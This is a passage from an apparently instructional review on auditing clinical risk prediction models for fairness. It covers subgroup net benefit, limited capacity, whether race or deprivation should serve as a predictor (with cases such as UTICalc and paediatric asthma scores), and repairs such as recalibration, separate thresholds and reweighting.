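The first model estimated the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people, to decide whom to refer to a diet and exercise programme. The threshold for referral was a 15% risk, and λ was 0.58, the reduction in diabetes reported for one such programme. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people. A value of 9,380 means the group is as well off as if 620 in 10,000 developed diabetes without any help and the rest stayed well.

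| | No referrals | Model with ethnicity as an input | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group, and it helped most in the groups where diabetes was most common. It reduced the gap between White and Asian patients from 421 to 373, a reduction of 48 (95% interval 32 to 66). This was only about 11% of the gap, because most people who developed diabetes either fell below the threshold or would not have been helped by the programme. A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian patients' risk and lowered their net benefit by 32 (16 to 49), more than half of what they had gained. A calibration check had already revealed the underestimate, but subgroup net benefit measured how much benefit these patients lost because of it.

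The second model selected people for lung cancer scans by their estimated six-year risk of the disease. The threshold was 1.5%, and λ, the estimated reduction in lung cancer deaths from screening, was 0.20. The researchers divided the patients into fifths by the Townsend score, a British measure of area deprivation. About 0.7% of the most deprived fifth developed lung cancer, compared with 0.2% of the least deprived, and 19% of the most deprived smoked, compared with 6% of the least deprived.

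Without screening, subgroup net benefit was 9,933 per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth and 9,975 in the least deprived. Screening guided by the model raised these figures to 9,938 and 9,976, which narrowed the gap from 42 to 38. The most deprived fifth gained 5.0 per 10,000 (4.2 to 5.8), more than twice as much as any other fifth. The gains are small because lung cancer is uncommon over six years and screening prevents only 20% of deaths from it. Adding deprivation to the model made no meaningful difference, unlike adding ethnicity to the diabetes model.

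### When there are too few places

All these figures apply only if everyone above the threshold gets the intervention. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate what a model achieves when capacity is limited. In the asthma clinic with complete records, 800 reviews for the children at 30% risk would bring 141 net true positives. With only the 400 places from the earlier example, the total would be 71, regardless of how the clinic divided them between the groups. If the clinic allocated the places by lottery, subgroup net benefit would be 0.909 in the higher-income group and 0.826 in the lower-income group. If it gave every place to lower-income children, the figures would be 0.900 and 0.835.

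In the lung cancer example, risks varied, so favouring one group lowered the overall benefit. The model selected 4.8% of people at the 1.5% threshold, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined what would happen with scans for only 3% or 1%. They tried cut-offs from 1.5% to 10%, setting one for the most deprived fifth and another for everyone else. They kept only the combinations that could not be improved for the most deprived fifth without lowering the overall benefit, a set known as a Pareto front. Throughout, they based the value of a false positive on the 1.5% threshold, because a shortage of scanners does not make an unneeded scan more harmful.

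With scans for 3% of people, the most deprived fifth could gain 4.2 per 10,000, but the overall benefit would fall by 0.8. With scans for 1%, this group gained 2.8 and the overall benefit fell by 0.7. The overall change is a weighted average, so the other four-fifths must have lost about 2 per 10,000 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The most deprived fifth gained only 5.0 from the full programme, so when scans are scarce, how a health service allocates them determines most of this group's benefit.

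Subgroup net benefit cannot settle whether that exchange is fair. It gives decision-makers the price, and they may prefer to pay for more scans.

### When groups gain differently from the same flag

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that a flag is worth the same to every family. Suppose only half of lower-income families can attend the review. The review's benefits and harms to the group both halve, and with the actual records, the group's net benefit falls from 0.826 to 0.813. The gap is then 0.104, wider than it would be without any reviews. Suppose instead that they all attend, but the treatment works half as well because some cannot afford the inhalers. An unneeded review still does as much harm as before, so their net benefit falls further, to 0.804, and the gap widens to 0.114. Even with complete records, the gap would still be 0.110.

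The UK Biobank results are more robust. White patients gained 7 per 10,000 from the diabetes model and Asian patients gained 55. If every White patient attended the programme, the gap would still narrow as long as more than about one in eight Asian patients attended. But this calculation accounts only for attendance, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used the same λ for every ethnic group.

Their formula allows a different λ and a different threshold for each group, but an auditor should not change one without considering the other. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. In the asthma clinic, if a review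 were half as effective for lower-income children but did the same harm, their threshold would rise from 15% to 26%.

When groups benefit differently from treatment, a pooled result can also favour the wrong strategy, even if the threshold is the same for everyone. In *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed two groups of equal size in which half the people had a disease. Treating a person with the disease added 60 points of quality of life in the first group and 45 in the second. The harm of unneeded treatment was also lower in the second group, so both had a threshold of 6.25%. The model identified 90% of cases in the first group and 98% in the second. Pooled net benefit was higher for the model than for treating everyone (0.469 against 0.467), but treating everyone gave a slightly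 higher average quality of life. This was because the model missed more people in the group that gained more from treatment.

They suggest three steps:

1. Calculate the difference in net benefit between the model and the alternative in each group.
2. If the model is better in every group, or worse in every group, the pooled conclusion is safe.
3. If the groups disagree, work out how much more valuable treatment would have to be in one group to reverse the pooled conclusion, and compare that ratio with evidence from trials.

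Wang and colleagues applied the steps to SCORE2, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke in European adults. They used a 3% risk threshold for cholesterol-lowering drugs, chosen to illustrate the method, not to guide treatment. Compared with treating everyone, using the model was better for women and slightly worse for men. The pooled result favoured the model, and would reverse only if treatment were more than 2.16 times as effective in men as in women. A meta-analysis found that treatment reduced major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87, so the conclusion held narrowly. It would have reversed if the reduction in women had been 12%.

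In the asthma clinic, using the model gives 94 per 1,000 more benefit than reviewing everyone in the higher-income group, but 6 per 1,000 less in the lower-income group. The pooled result favors the model, and it would reverse only if a needed review were worth 16 times as much to a lower-income child as to a higher-income child, which is implausible. The pooled result is therefore sound, but it does not show that the model is a good choice for lower-income children. Wang and colleagues note that a well-calibrated model should not do worse than treating everyone or no one, so a negative result in one group is a reason to check the model's calibration in that group.

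Subgroup net benefit only partly avoids this problem. It allows treatment to work better in one group than another, but still counts an untreated attack as equally bad for every child. If a parent also loses a job because of the attack, a lower-income family is harmed more than the formula assumes. Anderson and colleagues add that net benefit sums gains and losses, so it cannot represent the preferences of a family that would accept many unneeded tests to avoid a small chance of disaster. They used expected utility for UTICalc partly for this reason. Matos and colleagues consider subgroup net benefit particularly relevant to clinical decisions but want more testing on real data.

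Families' circumstances can also affect the threshold. An unneeded review may cost a parent on hourly pay a morning's wages and a parent with paid leave almost nothing. If lost wages doubled the harm to lower-income families, the formula would again put their threshold at 26%, and fewer of their children would qualify. Using that threshold would give children less care because their parents have less secure jobs. The clinic would do better to offer evening appointments, which reduce the harm, and to record who attends, so that the next audit can use a measured λ for each group.

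## Deciding whether ethnicity or deprivation should be a predictor

An auditor needs to know each child's ethnicity and socioeconomic status to compare groups. Whether the model should also use them to estimate risk is more disputed.

The asthma clinic could face this choice if it couldn't complete the missing records of 300 high-risk lower-income children and added family income to its second model instead. The model still couldn't identify these children among the 700 lower-income children it had estimated at 5% risk, so it would now give all 700 their average risk of 15.7%. Its estimates would be calibrated in both income groups, but every lower-income child would reach the 15% threshold. The clinic would then review the whole group, which has only slightly more net benefit than using the original model and far less than completing the records.

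### The case for including it

If the outcome is more common in one group for reasons that the other inputs don't capture, a model that leaves out group membership will underestimate that group's risk. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, showed this with a model that used only age and body mass index, using survey data on about 18,000 US adults. Among all people with an estimated diabetes risk of 1%, about 1% had the disease, but among Asian people with that estimate, about 2% did. Among White people with an estimate of 2%, just under 1.5% had diabetes. At the usual screening threshold of 1.5%, the model would therefore miss some Asian adults who should be tested and recommend testing for some White adults who don't need it.

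The errors remained when the researchers added socioeconomic data (income, insurance and food security), family history and several body measurements. The UK diabetes model that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested without ethnicity had the same problem.

Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that doctors should treat race like any other easily observed fact that improves a prediction, whether or not it causes the disease. On this view, better information, such as a patient's DNA and environment, might make race unnecessary, but until doctors have it, leaving race out gives patients a worse estimate. Including race can also compensate for poor records, much as including income does in the asthma clinic. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*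 describes research in which a race term helped offset differences in the quality of family-history data.

### How much patients gain

Adding a predictor may improve a model's calibration a lot but improve care only a little. Coots and colleagues set the cost of a diabetes test at 1 and the benefit of finding a case at 70, which makes testing worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.5%. An Asian adult with a true risk of 2% who doesn't get a test has an expected loss of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4, or $40 if a test costs $100. Adding race changed the recommendation for 16% of Asian adults. The average gain was about $7.70 across all Asian adults and about five cents for Black and Hispanic adults.

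The same team extended the analysis to three other decisions in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). They started from established models that use race, and removed it by averaging each person's estimates over the racial groups. Benefits are per 10,000 adults, in units of one needed intervention:

| Decision | Same recommendation either way | Benefit without race | Extra benefit with race |
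|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from any of the three. Few people's estimates crossed the threshold, and those people had risks close to it, where the benefit and harm of acting are nearly equal.

This reasoning fails when help is scarce, because capacity then sets the threshold and people just below it may have much to gain. If only the riskiest quarter of adults could get statins, using race would add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 to the 533 that Black patients would get without it. Leaving out a predictor is therefore a greater concern for a children's clinic with too few places than for a clinic that can treat everyone above its threshold.

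The results depend on the assumption that the models with race are right. That is doubtful for heart disease, because the US equations were developed with data on few Black patients, and critics have found the resulting estimates for Black patients badly calibrated. Including race can therefore make a model's predictions inaccurate for a group. It also does not always help the groups it is meant to describe. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, a model with race had a higher net benefit for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the version without it did better for Black and White patients.

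### The case for leaving it out

The main statement against using race in children's medicine is the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (Wright, Davis and colleagues, 2022). It describes race as a social construct that "has no place as a biologic proxy". Racial categories differ between countries, have changed over time and match genetic ancestry poorly. The Academy committed to revising or retiring every guideline that uses a patient's race in a clinical decision.

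The American Academy of Pediatrics has retired its 2011 guideline on urinary infections. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* explains that the guideline counted being White as a risk factor for girls and being non-Black as one for boys, so Black children were less likely to qualify for a urine test. Wright and colleagues traced the biological justification to a hypothesis about blood groups and how bacteria stick to the lining of the urinary tract. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis had said it needed further study, and nobody had tied it to race. *Revisiting race and ethnicity in clinical guidelines*, from Boston Children's, cites a 2022 review in which about 30% of US paediatric guidelines included a term for race or ethnicity.

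Adjusting lung tests for race can make the effects of social conditions look like biological differences. US spirometers, which measure how much air a patient can breathe out, lower the expected value by 10% to 15% for Black patients. With a 15% correction, a Black child who reaches only 85% of the uncorrected standard scores 100%, so the test can miss lung damage caused by polluted air.

Wright and colleagues want developers to replace race with direct measures of the conditions that make some groups sicker, so that doctors still take the effects of racism into account. However, their statement is a policy rather than a test of models, and its strongest examples are formulas that reduced or delayed care for Black patients. It is less useful for the Asian adults in the diabetes study. Leaving race out meant missed tests for them, and a long list of other measures did not make up for its absence.

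Omitting race and including it can both disadvantage a group in the same model. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examines a tool that recommends lung scans to adults according to how many days of life a scan would add. The tool underestimates African Americans' risk of dying of lung cancer if race is left out, but including race also brings in their shorter life expectancy, which lowers the number of days they stand to gain. The researchers propose keeping race in the calculation and rechecking people who narrowly miss out because their group has a shorter life expectancy, so that the adjustment can only increase a group's eligibility.

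### UTICalc with and without race

UTICalc is the best-documented paediatric case. The 2018 version used five yes-or-no inputs: age under 12 months, fever above 39°C, no other source of fever, being female or an uncircumcised boy, and being Black. Being Black lowered the estimate, so a Black baby could fall below the 2% threshold for a catheter sample when an otherwise identical baby who was not Black reached it. In 2020 the developers kept race in the model but added an alert for children whose result depended on it.

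The developers removed race in 2022, after examining whether it was a proxy for other factors. They pooled 16 studies with 17,845 children and found that race was associated with urinary infection, but that a past urinary infection and the duration of the fever could replace it as predictors, according to Medical Xpress' *Role of race in calculating UTI risk in children reassessed* (2022). The new version has six inputs, including whether the fever has lasted at least 48 hours. At the 2% threshold, it had a sensitivity of about 96% and a false positive rate of about 65%, almost the same as before. The developers expected testing of Black children to increase by 18% without finding more infections, Smith noted in a digest for JournalFeed.

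*Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version. It followed 2,561 children in two Canadian emergency departments, of whom 111 had an infection. At a 2% risk threshold, sensitivity was again 96% and the false positive rate 66%. Doctors using their own judgement tested 1,157 children and missed two infections, while UTICalc would have recommended 1,719 tests and missed four. Since 2023, UTICalc has recommended a test above 5%, no test below 2%, and a joint decision with the parents in between. Testing only above 5% would have missed 20 of the 111 infections. The study gives no results by race or family income, so it supports the new version's overall accuracy but not its fairness.

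Anderson and colleagues did compare racial groups. They applied the 2018 and 2022 versions to 292 children from the developers' test data. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 0.44 to 0.14, and many recommendations changed:

| | Children | Changed to a catheter | Changed to no catheter | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 112 | 27 | 7 | +20 |
| Other | 180 | 8 | 35 | −27 |

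The revision hardly changed the total number of catheterizations, but it shifted many of them from other children to Black children. Whether that helped Black children depends on how many more infections were found. At UTICalc's 2% threshold, the 20 extra catheterizations would be worthwhile if they found at least one more infection.

### Tracing the consequences with a decision tree

To compare the outcomes for families, Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree, a diagram of every choice and chance event that could follow a doctor's use of UTICalc:

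1. The doctor decides whether to take a catheter sample. Without one, the child gets no antibiotics, and any infection persists.
2. If there is a sample, the urine test is positive or negative.
3. The doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.
4. The child turns out to have an infection or not. Antibiotics fail in 10% of infections.
5. Each path ends in an outcome with a utility, a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

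Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome:

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome).

The researchers derived the utilities from medical bills. They assumed $900 for a basic emergency visit, $1,300 for a visit with a catheter, about $24 for the catheter itself and $4 for antibiotics. A child who is still ill comes back for another $900 visit. They then squared each bill's distance from $1,117.50, a figure chosen to make the two options equally good at a 2% risk, and rescaled the results. Their published costs and formula give these utilities:

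| Path | Bill | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No infection, no catheter | $900 | 0.996 |
| No infection, catheter, no antibiotics | $1,324 | 1.000 |
| No infection, catheter, antibiotics | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Infection, no catheter | $1,804 | 0.642 |
| Infection, catheter, antibiotics work | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Infection, catheter, no antibiotics | $2,228 | 0.007 |
| Infection, catheter, antibiotics fail | $2,232 | 0 |

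For a child with a 2% risk and no catheter, expected utility is 0.98 × 0.996 + 0.02 × 0.642, or about 0.989.

Average expected utility was 0.015 higher for Black children than for others with the 2018 version and 0.007 higher with the 2022 version. The change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and Anderson and colleagues concluded that a revision can make predictions fairer without making outcomes fairer.

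### Does the conclusion hold?

The general point is sound, but this analysis is weak evidence for it. The utilities are the most serious problem. A healthy child scores slightly higher with an unneeded catheter than without one, because $1,324 is closer to $1,117.50 than $900 is. A child whose infection goes untested scores 0.642, and one whose antibiotics fail scores 0, although both come back still ill. The researchers almost certainly didn't intend either result. Because the utilities are based on bills, they also leave out pain, kidney scarring and a parent's lost wages. Giving antibiotics without a test always came out best in the decision tree, so the researchers removed that option.

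Another difficulty is that Anderson and colleagues took each child's risk of infection from the version of UTICalc they were testing. If a version underestimates a group's risk, that group's expected utility goes up, because the calculation includes fewer infections. This could account for some of the apparent advantage for Black children under the 2018 version. Using the infections that actually occurred would avoid the problem.

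The test set is also small. The researchers excluded 92 of its 384 children because of missing data, including all 32 whose race was unknown. They don't report how many Black children had an infection, but the sensitivity gap varied so much between resamples (a standard deviation of 0.34) that probably ten or fewer did. The fall from 0.44 to 0.14 may therefore depend on two or three children.

Finally, the p-values do not match the reported changes and standard deviations. The gap in expected utility changed by 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A change three times its standard deviation would normally have a p-value of about 0.002, but the paper reports 0.44. The change in the sensitivity gap was twice its standard deviation, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.05, but the paper reports one below 0.0001. If the standard deviations are right, chance would not easily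 explain the narrowing of either gap, and the contrast between predictions and outcomes disappears. Even if the p-value of 0.44 is right, it does not show that the gap in expected utility stayed the same.

### Replacing race with deprivation in an asthma score

Two scores estimate whether a young child will develop asthma. The Asthma Predictive Index does not use race. The Pediatric Asthma Risk Score, which Cincinnati Children's published in 2018, has six inputs, one of which is whether the parents describe the child as Black. Pennington, Rasnick and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Fairness in Precision Medicine*, tested both on 590 Cincinnati children whom researchers had followed from birth and checked for asthma by age seven:

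| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Score: sensitivity | 88% | 57% |
| Risk Score: false positive rate | 45% | 17% |
| Risk Score: positive predictive value | 42% | 33% |
| Predictive Index: sensitivity | 63% | 53% |
| Predictive Index: false positive rate | 19% | 20% |
| Predictive Index: positive predictive value | 54% | 28% |

These rates imply that about 27% of the Black children and 13% of the White children developed asthma. That difference explains most of the gap in positive predictive value for the Predictive Index, whose false positive rates are almost equal. The Risk Score has much larger gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. It flags a larger share of Black children than White children, both among those who will develop asthma and among those who won't, as would be expected if being Black adds points. If a flag leads to a harmless check-up, these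 gaps favour Black children and disadvantage White children whose asthma the score misses.

Pennington and colleagues did not compare calibration, so their audit can't show whether the score gives race too much weight. They also applied a t-test to 100 bootstrap results, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. The dementia study from Mayo Clinic has the same problem.

The hospital has since tried replacing race with neighbourhood deprivation. In a study published in December 2025, Biagini and colleagues tested 11 deprivation indices in two groups of children. All 11 performed about as well as race, and 93% of children stayed in the same risk category, according to *A ‘Must Read’* from Cincinnati Children's. The children who changed category showed no clear pattern. A global index, which measures deprivation at a given address much less precisely, did worse than race. This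 is a problem because the score has users in at least 166 countries, most of which have no US census data.

The change is an improvement in that a White child in a poor, polluted neighbourhood can now get a higher estimate, and the score no longer implies that Black children's bodies are different. But the hospital's account gives no sensitivities by race, so it is unclear whether the gaps in the audit have narrowed. With 93% of children in the same category, the gaps may not have changed much. Makkad and colleagues report that neighbourhood indices overstate the deprivation of Black children compared with White children whose parents have similar schooling. An index may therefore predict as well as race partly because it still separates Black children from White children.

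Guidelines on adult heart disease also differ on whether to use race or ethnicity as a predictor. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* reports that the American Heart Association has dropped race from its equations and included a social deprivation index, while Singapore's score still uses ethnicity.

### When the neighbourhood adds nothing

Deprivation can be related to an outcome without improving its prediction. Moore, Chanci and colleagues (2025), in *Association of the child opportunity index with in-hospital mortality*, studied 14,761 admissions of children with suspected infection to two intensive care units in Atlanta. They predicted which children would die in hospital or still have organ failure a week after sepsis began, an outcome that occurred in 23% of admissions. One model used 228 items from the health record, such as vital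 signs, laboratory results and medicines. Another added 18 measures from the Child Opportunity Index.

The median child at one unit came from an area ranked 40th out of 100 in Georgia for opportunity, and at the other from an area ranked 57th. Moore and colleagues trained the models at each hospital in turn and tested them at the other. Models trained at the first hospital had an AUROC of 0.81 with or without the index. Those trained at the second had an AUROC of 0.82 without it and 0.81 with it. Yet some of the neighbourhood measures ranked among the 20 most influential inputs. A high rank shows only that a model relies on an input, which may repeat information in other inputs.

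This is probably because a child's blood pressure and level of consciousness on reaching intensive care already reflect much of the neighbourhood's effect. Living in a poor neighbourhood may make a child more likely to become seriously ill or to arrive late. The neighbourhood could matter more for predicting who gets sepsis or who returns to hospital after going home. Moore and colleagues suggest studying readmission next.

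Their result does not settle whether leaving the index out is fair. They compared average performance across all children and did not compare calibration by level of opportunity, so a model without the index might still underestimate risk in the poorest neighbourhoods.

### Making the choice

A developer can start by asking what the attribute stands for and whether the clinic can measure that directly. UTICalc's developers found two such measures, both clinical facts that any parent can supply. An asthma clinic might ask about damp, smoking and earlier attacks treated elsewhere. The developer can then fit the model with and without the attribute, compare calibration near the threshold in each group, and count how many children's recommendations change and in which direction. If few change, the clinic loses little by leaving the attribute out. If leaving it out would deny many children in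 one group help they need, the clinic should keep it until it finds a better measure.

Label bias can reverse this advice. Suppose 20% of children in each income group have an asthma attack, but the clinic records only half of the attacks in lower-income children. A model with income as an input would give a lower-income child a lower risk estimate than a higher-income child with the same symptoms, yet it would appear perfectly calibrated in both groups when checked against the clinic's records. Coots and colleagues warn that including race can make matters worse when labels are biased, so the developer should check the recorded outcome for this bias before comparing the two versions.

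Using race as a predictor also presents practical obstacles. A yes-or-no field cannot record that a child has one Black parent and one who is not Black, and Smith asks what a doctor should enter in that case. Some families may also object to the use of race in their child's care, although Manski knew of no research on how many patients feel this way.

A clinic that removes ethnicity or income from its model should still record it, because otherwise nobody can check how the new model performs in each group. Even Wright and colleagues, who want race removed from clinical formulas, think it is important to keep collecting health data by race and ethnicity.

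## Reducing a gap once it is found

The right repair depends on the cause of the gap, which the earlier checks usually reveal:

| What the audit found | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcome misses more need in one group | Label bias | A better outcome measure, then a new model |
| One group's inputs are missing more often | Incomplete records | Outreach and data collection |
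| One group's risk is higher than estimated, but the ranking is good | Systematic under-prediction | Recalibration |
| Ranking is poor in one group even with complete records | Inputs that predict badly in that group | New inputs or a new model |

The first step is to address label bias, because every other repair uses the recorded outcome as its target. Roller and colleagues tested a model that sorts emergency patients in Germany by urgency. It recognised 78% of the children in the most urgent category, compared with 86% of all patients in that category. But staff tend to rate children as more urgent than they are, and a manual check found that about 30% of all the urgency ratings were wrong. Some of the children the model missed may therefore not have been urgent, and training it to close the gap could make it reproduce the staff's errors.

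In the asthma clinic, the second model misses most attacks in lower-income children because 300 high-risk children have incomplete records. Staff could ask parents about attacks treated elsewhere, request records from other hospitals and phone families who seldom attend. If they completed half of the 300 records, sensitivity in the lower-income group would rise from 45% to about 68% without any change to the model. Staff would have to keep doing this, because completing old records to train a better model does not help a child whose record is still incomplete when the model estimates the risk.

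If a model ranks one group's children poorly even though their records are complete, the developer can train a separate model for that group. If the new model ranks them no better, the problem is probably the inputs. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built a separate diabetes model for each ethnic group, also using data from similar patients in the other groups. These models did about as well as a simpler, single model with ethnicity as an input.

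### Recalibrating one group

Recalibration corrects the estimates without retraining the model:

1. Take children from the group whose data the developer did not use for training.
2. Fit the calibration regressions described earlier to find the intercept and, if there are enough outcomes, the slope.
3. Apply the correction to the log odds of each child's estimate.
4. Draw a new calibration curve, using other children from the same group.

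If lower-income children's odds of an attack were twice what a model estimated at every level of risk, the correction would add 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to their log odds. An estimate of 10% would become 18%, and one of 20% would become 33%. The ranking of these children by estimated risk would not change, but those originally estimated at 10% would move above the clinic's 15% threshold.

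This works much less well when the fault is in the records. Adding the second model's intercept of 0.65 would raise lower-income children's estimates from 5% to 9% and from 30% to 45%. The observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.0, but the clinic would flag the same children as before, and the high estimates, which had been correct, would be too high. Correcting the slope as well would give the right averages, but the clinic would then flag every lower-income child, as it would if it added income to the model.

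A single correction for all patients can also widen a gap. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes a model recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits one intercept and one slope to everyone. Calibration improved overall, but the differences between groups grew, including those by sex and by housing instability. In the asthma clinic, a single intercept for all 2,000 children would correct the predicted total, but the higher-income group, whose estimates had been correct, would then have 26% fewer attacks than predicted.

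### Setting separate thresholds

The developer can instead leave the estimates alone and give each group its own threshold:

1. Calculate each group's sensitivity and false positive rate at every possible threshold.
2. Choose which rates must match, and how closely.
3. Among the combinations of thresholds that meet this requirement, pick the one with the fewest errors.
4. If no combination meets it, choose at random between two thresholds for some patients.

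If a group's estimates are systematically too low, lowering the threshold for that group can have the same effect as recalibration. For example, if lower-income children's true odds are double their estimated odds, a threshold of about 8% for them flags the same children as correcting their estimates and keeping the threshold at 15%. Recalibration is better because the doctor and the family then see the right number. If the estimates are already correct, separate thresholds mean that the clinic treats two children with the same risk differently.

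Using a separate threshold for each group is also difficult in practice. Staff need to know each child's group when they use the model, and a child recorded in the wrong income group gets the wrong threshold. Someone has to decide what to do when a child's group is unknown or the child belongs to two groups. A small group's threshold may also be based on only a few outcomes.

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in healthcare by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026). Income is not listed, but a threshold that depends on ethnicity treats patients differently on a listed ground. Recalibration by ethnicity raises a similar question. A hospital may also face a complaint if it does nothing about a model with unequal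 errors, so it should take legal advice before deciding whether to adjust the model.

### Levelling down

A developer can make two groups' results equal by making the better-served group's results worse. This is called levelling down. The asthma clinic could close the gap in its second model's sensitivity in two ways, or it could give priority to completing the records:

| | Sensitivity (higher-, lower-income) | Reviews | Attacks flagged in advance |
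|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60%, 45% | 500 | 150 |
| Review fewer higher-income children | 45%, 45% | 450 | 135 |
| Review more lower-income children, at random | 60%, 60% | 691 | 180 |
| Complete the lower-income records | 60%, 90% | 800 | 240 |

The option in the second row satisfies equal opportunity, but it leaves no lower-income child better off, and 15 higher-income children who will have an attack lose their review. The option in the last row helps the most children, although it has the largest gap.

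Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, found levelling down in real data. They used 366,825 records of adults taking medication for opioid addiction, and predicted who would drop out of treatment early. All four of their algorithms wrongly flagged Black patients far more often than White patients. They then tried three repairs. The table gives the gap in false positive rate between the two groups, in percentage points:

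| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighting | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Constrained training | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Constrained training fits the model many times, each time giving more weight to patients in groups that exceed the permitted gap. The result is a random mixture of these models, so two identical patients could get different predictions. Setting a separate threshold for each group did little to reduce the neural network's gap, probably because most of its estimates were close to 0 or 1.

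The repairs often raised the error rate in at least one group, so they were less successful than the table suggests. With separate thresholds, the false positive rate sometimes rose for both Black and White patients while the gap between them shrank. Equal rates may also have been the wrong aim. A flag in this setting should bring extra support, and Black patients dropped out more often (60% of treatment episodes, compared with 53% for White patients). The unrepaired models also caught more of the Black patients who dropped out, so closing the gap could take support away from some of them.

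To detect levelling down, an auditor compares each group's results before and after the repair, not just the gap between them. If the gap has narrowed but the worse-served group has not improved, the repair has levelled down. The total number of cases found is a useful second check. Subgroup net benefit also captures harm from extra false positives, which sensitivity does not. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues showed this by simulating a policy that referred a random 5% of people to the diabetes programme. The policy narrowed the gap between White and Asian patients by 25 units per 10,000, but only because the unneeded referrals harmed both groups.

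### Reweighting and adding data

Reweighting changes how much each child counts during training. The usual weight for a child in group *a* with outcome *y* is

weight = (share of all children in group *a* × share of all children with outcome *y*) ÷ share of all children with both.

In the asthma clinic, half the children are in the lower-income group, 15% of all children have an attack, and 10% are lower-income children who have an attack. The weight for those children is 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 0.75:

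| | Had an attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| Lower-income | 0.75 | 1.06 |

After weighting, both groups appear to have a prevalence of 15%. Weighting could help if the difference in the records came from biased recording. Here the difference is real, and the method gives less weight to the attacks that the model already misses. A model that used income as an input would learn to underestimate lower-income children's risk.

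Reweighting may do better than removing an attribute. In a study of Medicaid patients described in *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, reweighting reduced racial bias in postpartum depression scores more than leaving out race did. But any method that changes the mix of patients in the training data can distort the model's estimates, so the developer should recalibrate afterwards. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, the developers trained a model on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital visit, and its estimates were far too high for ordinary patients.

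Collecting more data on the worse-served group can also reduce accuracy for some patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding data using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others there. Then they added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or more patients from the same one, and measured how accuracy changed in each ethnic group. At one hospital, data from any source improved accuracy for Black and White patients but reduced it for those recorded as "other". At another, accuracy improved for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients, even when the extra data came from the same hospital.

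The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best, median and worst choice of extra data. The second figure in each cell is the change when the researchers also recalibrated the model:

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2, +3.4 | +2.3, +2.8 | +6.1, +8.7 |
| Median | +0.6, +1.5 | +0.7, +2.2 | +1.2, +0.1 |
| Worst | −4.1, −5.9 | −3.4, +1.2 | −3.4, −13.0 |

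Tan and colleagues conclude that adding data and recalibrating work best together, and that the combination also improves the worst cases, but in their table the worst case improved only for White patients. They fitted each recalibration to just 200 patients, most of whom would have been White at nearly every hospital, which may explain why it worked poorly for the other groups.

Choosing the hospital with the most patients from the target group, the highest share of them, or the most similar patients did not reliably identify which data would help. A better guide was whether the new data brought the share of patients flagged in a group closer to the share who had the outcome. That link is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags the wrong number of patients must misclassify some of them. The gains from the best source may also be inflated, since the researchers identified it from the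 test results. At the hospital with the lowest share of Black patients, a test set of 400 would include only about six of them.

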